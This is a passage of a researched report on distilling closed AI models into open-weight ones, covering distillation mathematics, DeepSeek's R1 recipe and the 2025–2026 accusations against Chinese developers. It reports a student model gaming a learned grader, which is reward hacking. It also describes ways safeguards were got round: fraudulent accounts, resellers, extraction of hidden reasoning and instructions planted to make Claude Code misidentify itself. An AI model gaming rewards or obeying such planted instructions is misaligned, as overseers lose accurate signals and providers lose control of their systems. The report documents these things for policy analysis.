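# Distillation of closed AI models into open-weight models, and what it means for state compliance

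## How a closed model's answers can train an open-weight model

Distillation trains one AI model on the outputs of another. Researchers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers. But a developer can also distil a model it does not own, without seeing its inner workings, because all it needs from the teacher is answers, which AI companies sell.

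That opens up a sequence like this:

1. A firm in one country trains a powerful model, keeps it on its own servers and sells access to it.
2. A developer in another country gets access, openly or under false names, sends in a great many questions and stores the answers.
3. The developer trains a model of its own on those answers.
4. The developer publishes the trained model as a file that anyone can download.
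5. Somebody, anywhere, downloads the file and runs it with no company watching.

Suppose the first country had promised other governments that its AI would not help anyone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks, which this report calls a weapons-assistance prohibition. Its inspectors visit the firm after the fifth step and find the original model on its guarded servers, still refusing the requests it should refuse. Nothing at the firm is out of order, but a model with some of the same abilities may now be running on machines that neither the firm nor its government can reach. Whether the country has kept its promise is a legal question, but it depends on the technical question of how text alone can transfer an ability from one model to another.

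A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access to a model, from systems that no outsider can use to systems released with their weights, code and data. A closed model is closer to the first of these. Its developer keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service the developer controls, often an API (a programming interface through which a customer's software sends requests and gets answers back). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

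The difference matters because of safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks that keep a model from helping with serious harm. The filters and account checks run on the provider's servers and are not part of the weights. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone who has them can train it away. After a model is published, hosting sites can take it down, as Bengio and colleagues note, which stops casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already made.

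The provider state is the one with jurisdiction over the firm that runs the teacher, and the releasing state is the one with jurisdiction over the developer that trains and publishes the student. Covert distillation is distillation that breaks the provider's terms and hides who is asking. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, calls it "illicit" in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but accepts that distillation itself is a common and legitimate method. Anthropic worries that the fourth step, publication, spreads the capabilities beyond any single government's control.

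### Matching the whole distribution

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the name "distillation" and the standard method, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. The method was meant to compress a developer's own large, slow network, or a group of networks, into one small enough to serve to large numbers of users.

A trained network outputs more than its top answer. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, gives every digit a probability. For one image of a 2, it might give a one-in-a-million chance that the digit is a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance that it is a 7. For a different 2, it might do the reverse. These tiny probabilities show which 2s look more like 3s and which look more like 7s, information that the label "2" doesn't contain. A student that learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities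 therefore learns much more from each example than one that learns from labels.

The trouble is that probabilities of one in a million barely register in training. Hinton and his co-authors fixed this with a temperature. A network first computes a raw score for each option, called a logit and written $z_i$, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

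At $T=1$ this is the network's ordinary output. Raising $T$ flattens it. A teacher that gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives them roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at a temperature of 2, so the unlikely options become large enough to learn from. The student trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to $T=1$ once training is over. Writing $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, $y$ for the correct label and $\lambda$ for a weight between 0 and 1, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

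$$L = -\lambda\, T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; (1-\lambda)\log q_y$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which is smallest when their probabilities agree. The second is ordinary training on the right answer. Hinton and colleagues found it helpful at a low weight, and it drops out when no labels exist. Raising the temperature reduces the first term's influence by a factor of about $T^2$, so multiplying the term by $T^2$ restores it.

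In one of their experiments, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student's only information about 3s was the small probability that the teacher assigned to "3" when it looked at other digits. After they corrected a single number in the student, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. This was a toy problem, and the student had the teacher's full probabilities to work from, so the result doesn't show that a student trained on a chatbot's answers about cooking would also learn chemistry. But it does show that leaving a subject out of the training examples doesn't guarantee that the student learns nothing about it.

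### What an API leaves to work with

Like the digit reader, a language model assigns probabilities to its possible outputs. It does this at each position in a text, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the system then picks one token and moves to the next position. In full distillation, the student would match all of these probabilities at every position, but the customer of a closed model normally sees only the chosen token. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this the black-box setting in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*. Most of the classical methods do not work in it because they need the teacher's probabilities or internal states. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, writes in the Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026) that distillation in the technical sense is impossible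 through an API, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what developers do today.

What they do is supervised fine-tuning: further training in which the student learns to reproduce example answers token by token. If $x$ is the question and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

or, in words, minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the student gave to each token the teacher actually produced. This is the loss that developers use for ordinary text too. Only the origin of the text has changed. There is even a small convenience in it, since the classical methods want teacher and student to chop text into tokens in the same way, while plain text can be chopped again to suit any student.

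An example with three possible tokens shows how much the customer loses. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student currently gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the full list in hand, the cross-entropy (using natural logarithms) is

$$-(0.7\log 0.5 + 0.2\log 0.3 + 0.1\log 0.2) \approx 0.887$$

About 0.802 of that is the teacher's uncertainty, which training the student can't reduce. The other 0.085 is the gap between the two models, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

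An API customer sees only the token the teacher produces. If that is the first token, the student's loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. The training example doesn't show how the teacher splits the remaining 0.3 between the other two tokens, and a teacher with probabilities of 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25 would often have produced the same example. Training on it raises the first token's score and lowers the other two by amounts that depend on the probabilities the student already assigned them.

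Repeated sampling solves this problem. The table lists how each possible draw changes the student, and the average change when the teacher draws each token in proportion to its probability.

| Token the teacher produces | How often | Student's loss | Push on the student's three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.693 | +0.5, −0.3, −0.2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.204 | −0.5, +0.7, −0.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.609 | −0.5, −0.3, +0.8 |
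| Average over many draws | | 0.887 | +0.2, −0.1, −0.1 |

Each draw pushes too hard, and three times in ten it pushes the first token in the wrong direction. But the average loss is 0.887, the same as in the full calculation, and the average push is the teacher's probabilities minus the student's, exactly what the student would have received from the full list.

The same holds for whole answers. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) wanted a student translation model to match its teacher's probabilities over complete sentences. There are too many possible sentences to sum over, but they pointed out that the sum is an average over the teacher's own outputs, so a developer can estimate it by sampling outputs from the teacher and training the student on them. In practice they used one sentence per input, the best one found by a search through the teacher's options.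 For German to English, the sentence from the simplest version of that search held on average only about 1.3% of the teacher's probability, yet the method worked well. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. The core of the method is still to train a teacher, have it generate outputs, and train the student on them, although someone else may now have trained the teacher.

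*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proves the averaging result for random draws and measures how well it holds in a real training run. The paper compares two ways of keeping a dozen tokens per position from a teacher's list. When tokens were drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities, the resulting update to the student pointed within 4 degrees of the update from the full list. When the twelve most likely tokens were kept, it was off by 58 degrees. Random draws are noisy but unbiased, while keeping only the most likely tokens introduces a bias that more data cannot correct. In the three-token example, keeping the top two and rescaling gives 0.78, 0.22 and 0, so the student learns that the third token never occurs.

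This is harder to do through an API. Anshumann and colleagues had the teacher's probabilities and could draw many times at the same position. A customer gets one draw per position per answer, and a second answer to the same question has usually diverged from the first after a sentence or two. The averaging has to happen across thousands of roughly similar positions in different answers, through the student weights they all share, which works but takes a lot of text. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation more expensive without preventing it, and gives anyone who distils through an API a reason to collect large amounts of text.

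A teacher's answers may also contain some of its own training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues found that models readily repeat examples from their training, sometimes almost word for word, including examples from the carefully built datasets that developers use to teach mathematics or safe behaviour. A student trained on a model's outputs is then partly training on the teacher's original data, which can be among its developer's most valuable assets. The researchers tested only open models, and their prompting method depended on control over formatting that closed services normally withhold. It is less clear how much training data appears in a closed model's everyday answers.

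### Three jobs for a teacher

The simplest method is to have the closed model write answers and train the open-weight model to imitate them. The answers can include the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. If the provider hides the trace, a developer can ask the model for a substitute. Anthropic describes prompts that gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. For training, this reasoning only has to be a good route to the answer, even if the model reached the answer another way.

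A known weakness of imitation is that during training the student only continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Cui and colleagues give this as the reason for the recent turn toward methods that train the student on its own attempts.

The teacher can also serve as a grader in reinforcement learning, where the student tries a question several times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses. The student makes sixteen attempts per question, and each attempt's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four attempts, of which one is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one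 about −0.6. If every attempt gets the same score, the student learns nothing from that group.

A short program can score arithmetic or code. For an essay, or a plan with no single right answer, the developer needs a judge, and a stronger model makes a good one. For some reasoning questions, DeepSeek gave its own earlier model, V3, the reference answer and an attempt, and had it classify the attempt as correct or incorrect. Anthropic reports that Claude was used similarly, to grade work against a rubric so that its grades could serve as the reward for someone else's model.

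Lambert points out in Interconnects that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating the student's own attempts, which nobody can buy from another company's API, so a developer that uses an outside grader still needs the chips. The saving is larger for grading, because the developer can store the grades and reuse them. Guo and colleagues had V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair with the order shuffled, kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and trained a separate model to predict the verdicts. That model then did the grading. The adversarial methods that Cui and colleagues study need even less from the teacher. A critic model learns to distinguish the teacher's stored answers from the student's new ones, and the student is rewarded when the critic mistakes its answers for the teacher's. Closing the customer's account at that stage would not stop the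 training, because the training loop no longer calls the teacher.

Student models can learn to exploit flaws in a learned grader. In one DeepSeek run, the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming problems got worse. The company ended up using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

The third job is inventing tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of hard, varied questions whose answers can be checked. Anthropic says that some of the traffic it caught was aimed at producing the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that such training needs. DeepSeek provides a detailed example, again using a model of its own. It had 7,655 problems from programming contests but not the hidden test cases that decide whether a solution passes, so it had its V2.5 model write programs that generate tests. It threw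 out any test that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest it picked those that exposed known wrong ones. In a case like this, the teacher supplies the tasks or the tests, and the student may train only on its own attempts, never on a sentence that the teacher wrote. Whether that still counts as distillation depends partly on how the term is defined, and any rule about "training on a model's outputs" would have to settle the question.

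### The documented case: R1 into Qwen and Llama

Developers who covertly distil other people's models do not publish their methods, so the best available account of what the third step of the chain involves is DeepSeek's published distillation of its own model. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model, and six smaller models trained on the kind of output R1 produces. DeepSeek built the six from existing open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family.

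Guo and colleagues assembled a large set of prompts, mostly in mathematics and programming with some science and logic, for which a program or a reference answer could show whether a solution was right. They had a partly trained version of R1 answer each prompt several times, then discarded every wrong answer and any whose working mixed languages or was too messy to read. About 600,000 worked solutions were left. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation, factual questions and software repair, many of them reused from V3's training data.

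The final set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Mathematics and code made up nine tenths of those tokens. The team then fine-tuned each of the six student models on the whole set, going through it two or three times. They did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although they expected that it would have improved them a good deal. The students did well enough to change how people think about distillation.

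Guo and colleagues estimate that creating the 800,000 fine-tuning examples took 5,000 hours of chip time, or about $10,000 at rental prices. The reinforcement learning that first produced the reasoning ability in R1's precursor took 101,000 hours. A developer using someone else's model as the teacher would pay more, because the owner would charge retail prices and the developer might have to buy through resellers. Distillation is still attractive because generating examples of reasoning takes much less chip time than first developing the ability.

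DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1, so it could have trained the students on R1's full output probabilities or anything else inside the model. Its published recipe used only filtered text from R1. An API customer could therefore follow nearly the same recipe, because it can also send prompts, check the answers and discard the bad ones, though it may not be able to see the teacher's reasoning.

### From Alpaca to reasoning traces

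The same basic method had a poor reputation two years earlier. In 2023, developers made a wave of cheap models, including Stanford's Alpaca, by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on the output of OpenAI's models, and some claimed near parity with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitators on up to 150 million tokens. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitators had gained almost nothing over the models they started from. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and the raters missed the errors. Narrow imitation worked far better. Training on about 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs, modeled on one factual test and generated by ChatGPT from ten seed examples,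 greatly improved results on that test.

Then teacher models began to write out their reasoning. OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later with its reasoning visible. A final answer of "145" gives the student only a token or two to learn from, while the mathematics examples in DeepSeek's set run to about 6,100 tokens each. Every one of those tokens is a target in the loss above, including those where the teacher doubts a step, checks it and backs out, so the student can imitate the procedure. DeepSeek also kept only solutions that reached the right answer, which reduced the risk of fluent but wrong imitation of the Alpaca kind.

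The traces account for only part of this success, though. Gudibande and colleagues had concluded that broad imitation would need either an enormous amount of data or much better starting models. DeepSeek used nearly thirty times as much data as their largest run, and the Qwen and Llama models of late 2024 were far stronger than the LLaMA of early 2023. The 2023 result was correct for its time, but those conditions have since been met.

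Most closed models now show users only a summary of their reasoning, or none of it. Google at first let users of its Gemini models read the full reasoning but soon stopped, and Lambert thinks this was probably because it feared distillation.

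## What Chinese developers have been accused of since 2025, and their answers

### R1 and the first claims

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and the accusations started the following week. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. OpenAI's terms forbid distillation by anyone building a competitor. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen people they linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but neither he nor the two companies published their evidence.

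DeepSeek gave its fullest answer eight months later, to the referees who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*. Its researchers wrote that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They said R1's base model had trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek had not added such text on purpose. Almost any developer that trains on the recent web would have to admit the same accidental exposure. The answer covers only R1's reasoning and its base model, not whatever DeepSeek may have done for writing, legal work or later versions.

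In a memo to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to free-ride on American models. OpenAI said that accounts tied to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically.

### Anthropic's first count

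Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, which targeted coding and the use of software tools. It attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, on coding, data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000. Some of its prompts asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

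Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so it alleged two breaches, using Claude without permission and training on its answers. The companies gained access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

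Anthropic claimed high confidence in all three attributions, based mainly on network addresses, payment patterns and request metadata that outsiders can't inspect.

### The quarrel over Kimi K3

In July 2026 the dispute moved from accounts to a particular model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The newly launched model had 2.8 trillion parameters and coding results comparable to those of the best closed American models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist". According to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs.

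Moonshot had denied part of this a day before Kratsios spoke, because rumours were already going around. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reported for the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* that Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, rejected the idea that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and credited a new architecture. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 expert sub-networks at a time, and Moonshot says the design changes make K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked K3 because open-weight models cut into the returns on frontier research, but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

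Huang's denial does not rule out some use of Claude's answers. A developer can design its own architecture, train the model for months on its own data and still add another company's outputs near the end.

The same point weakens Moonshot's best-known reply. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. (The Chinese press dates the launch to the early hours of 17 July.) Nobody could train a model of that size from scratch in two weeks, but developers usually add a teacher's outputs during fine-tuning, which is short. At the rate DeepSeek reported for R1, 200 chips could generate a full set of training examples in about a day, and MiniMax had apparently needed only a day to switch teachers.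 Xian's dates rule out a K3 built on Fable from the start, but Moonshot could still have added Fable's answers late in training, though Kratsios had shown no proof that it did.

Shen reports that several AI researchers sided with Moonshot. They called the accusations political or reckless, and some objected to the word "theft" because a model's output is not under copyright.

### The September advisory

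On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made the accusation formally in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's brand outside China). The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

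The advisory's account of how the companies got access is much like Anthropic's. According to the agencies, the companies used cloud providers, aggregators and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers, which cost less than paying for each request. The agencies add that MiniMax planted instructions meant to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. They call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

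The agencies' most ambitious claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone doesn't establish it. DeepSeek's own distilled models show that "billions of tokens" is plenty for serious fine-tuning, but V3's initial training used 14.8 trillion, thousands of times more. Counting requests can't show which quantity matters more, because that depends on what each stage of training contributes.

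The advisory also lists the teachers each company used, so readers can check the agencies' account against release dates. The agencies name twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3, but DeepSeek kept updating both. The table therefore matches each listed teacher with the first DeepSeek release it could have helped to train.

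| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed teachers first available in time |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1, original versions | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

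OpenAI never sold a GPT-4 Nano, so the table assumes that the agencies mean the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

Later versions therefore explain most of the list only if "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, in which case the stated period is wrong. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, so nobody could have distilled it by mid-2025. Even the more generous matches leave little time for distillation, since Sonnet 4 came out only six days before R1-0528.

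The list supports the original accusation even less. The only models on it that could have taught the January 2025 version of R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the obvious American teacher for a reasoning model at the time, isn't listed. The agencies do assert that DeepSeek targeted reasoning abilities to train R1, but nothing in their list of teachers contradicts what DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees about the first version.

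Moonshot's list has problems too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published as an open-weight model, so Moonshot could have downloaded it and distilled it on its own machines without deceiving anyone. It also counts Google's image model twice, once as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and once as Nano Banana. Perhaps the agencies copied model names from code or traffic records without sorting them. These problems don't show that the campaigns never happened, and the agencies may well hold better evidence than they published. But the advisory is not a reliable account of which models were used to train which others.

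### Anthropic's second count

The same month brought much larger figures. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company attributes new campaigns to seven Chinese developers. Five of them are also in the advisory. Anthropic leaves out StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. It gives totals for five developers:

| Firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Student models named | Open weights? |
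|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 | Some versions |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Kimi, no version given | K2 yes; K3 announced as open |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | None | Its main models, yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | GLM | Many versions, including GLM-5 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Future MiMo models | Some versions |

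The totals cover different periods, so they aren't a fair way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's roughly 250,000. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million and peaked at nearly 3 million. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about eighty times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

Anthropic also includes traffic in which Claude graded answers, cleaned up data or helped with the companies' own research, so an exchange isn't the same thing as a training example. Some of the traffic came from ordinary customers' questions. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their users' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers for training,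 while DeepSeek picked out users of outside coding tools and relayed their requests to Claude Opus.

As a result, Claude answered people whom Anthropic would never have accepted as customers, including engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau and an IT operator handling data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. The users thought they were talking to a Chinese model. This is a second way a closed model's abilities can reach people the provider state means to exclude, and it doesn't require anyone to train a student model.

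Much of the remaining effort went into extracting Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic hides. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning inside tags before answering, and then turned the transcripts into fine-tuning data for Qwen. Claude also returns a coded reference to its hidden reasoning so that a conversation can be continued later. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Another developer, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different extraction trick, and built its main campaign from the few that worked.

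Xiaomi recorded users' sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to make better training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to collect those sessions. Zhipu fed captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up, and separately tried to copy American models' hacking skills.

SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. SenseTime's method is hard to address with rules that focus on suspicious accounts, because the people using Claude may have been ordinary users with no connection to SenseTime.

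Distillation turns paid access to a closed model into a file that anyone can copy only if the student model's weights are published. The clearest cases are in the advisory, which names DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and MiniMax's M2, all released with open weights. The agencies also name StepFun's Step 4 as a student but don't say whether it was open. Moonshot's K3 was still available only as a service when Kratsios accused the company, though Huang had promised the full weights by 27 July. It is unclear whether the largest alleged campaign, Alibaba's, produced open models. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has kept its "Max" versions on its own servers, and Anthropic's reference to Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 doesn't distinguish between them. Xiaomi has similarly published some MiMo models and launched others, including MiMo-V2-Pro, only as a service.

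Anthropic's report also doesn't support the most famous accusation. The NSA, CISA and the FBI state that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Fable is Anthropic's own model, yet Anthropic says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus and doesn't mention Fable in that case. It says only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. Anthropic may know more than it published, but for now the claim that K3 was trained on Fable data relies on statements by US officials.

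The accusers also have something to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse. 李 cites figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that put the cost of K3 at about $0.94 per task, against $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. In its February disclosure, Anthropic argued that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, and so strengthens the case for the chip export controls that it has long supported. The US government is not neutral either. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". These interests are a reason to want someone else to check the accusations. They do not make the accusations false, and a provider's own records are where one would expect to find evidence of fraudulent accounts.

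### Beijing's answers

Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government rather than the companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them about the advisory (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Anthropic's two disclosures contain no reply from any of the companies they name.

The dispute began with K3. On 27 July China's commerce ministry said, much as Xian had, that US officials had ignored the close release dates of Chinese and American models, and that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the statement, in which the ministry also promised "all necessary measures" if Washington went ahead with sanctions. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*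 (2026) reports that the ministry also said that day that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

After the advisory, the foreign ministry responded in general terms. According to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026), its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, asked the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. The commerce ministry gave a fuller argument, which Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports in English. The ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and that Washington is politicizing a normal commercial matter to protect its lead in computing power and data.

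The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), goes further. In it, the ministry objects to security agencies taking up the interests of individual companies. It also attacks the terms of service that the Chinese developers allegedly broke. The ministry says that some American AI companies abuse their market position by imposing sweeping regional restrictions on users, and that the advisory looks like an attempt to give those restrictions official backing.

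This part of the reply comes closest to the actual complaint. The ministry argues that the rule that made the false identities, stolen cards and hidden resellers necessary was unfair, but it doesn't discuss those methods. Its argument might be a reason to change the rule, but it isn't a denial that anyone evaded it.

The double-standards argument has a similar limit. American developers do train on Chinese models' outputs, and the ministry says their own research reports disclose it. But DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so a developer in California can distil it without using a false name. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that distillation is wrong in itself, but neither Anthropic nor the three agencies make that claim.

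US Commerce Department officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, warning that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters revealed the exchange in November, in a report carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

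This account of the Chinese reply comes from a US official, and China's Cyberspace Administration did not comment on it. If it is accurate, China accepted in principle that some distillation might call for action, but did not say which. Its condition would be hard to meet, though, if the researchers who defended K3 are right that model outputs carry no copyright.

### What Chinese researchers have published

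Some of the practice needs no accusation, because the people who did it wrote it up. For the November report, Reuters went through more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne describes three of the papers in some detail:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
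- In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the results before training smaller Qwen models on them.
- In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to produce such plans.

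The second paper comes closest to an admission by one of the accused companies. It shows that Alibaba trained Qwen models on outputs from OpenAI's models and did not hide it. It does not show that Alibaba used Anthropic's models or ran thousands of fraudulent accounts a year later. The training may not have broken OpenAI's terms, which restrict using outputs to build competing models but allow exceptions.

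A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers because they are short of computing power and can train repeatedly on the answer to a single expensive query to an American model. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found Chinese military researchers describing how they had trained domestic systems for defence work on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

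Reuters found that official Chinese documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. That fits the agencies' phrase about government "awareness" but is much weaker than direction. According to AsiaOne, a US official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed the gap. Two people familiar with how Chinese developers work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

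## Three views of what distillation calls for

People arguing about distillation agree on more than their language suggests. Anthropic and the three US agencies accept that the technique is legitimate. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia and a prominent defender of Chinese open models, thinks companies should face consequences if they break contracts. They disagree about how much harm covert distillation does and what a government can usefully do about it. One group wants to stop it at the source. A second thinks the alarm will do more damage than the distillation. A third would punish the fraud but assumes that the models' answers will get out anyway.

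### Stop it at the source

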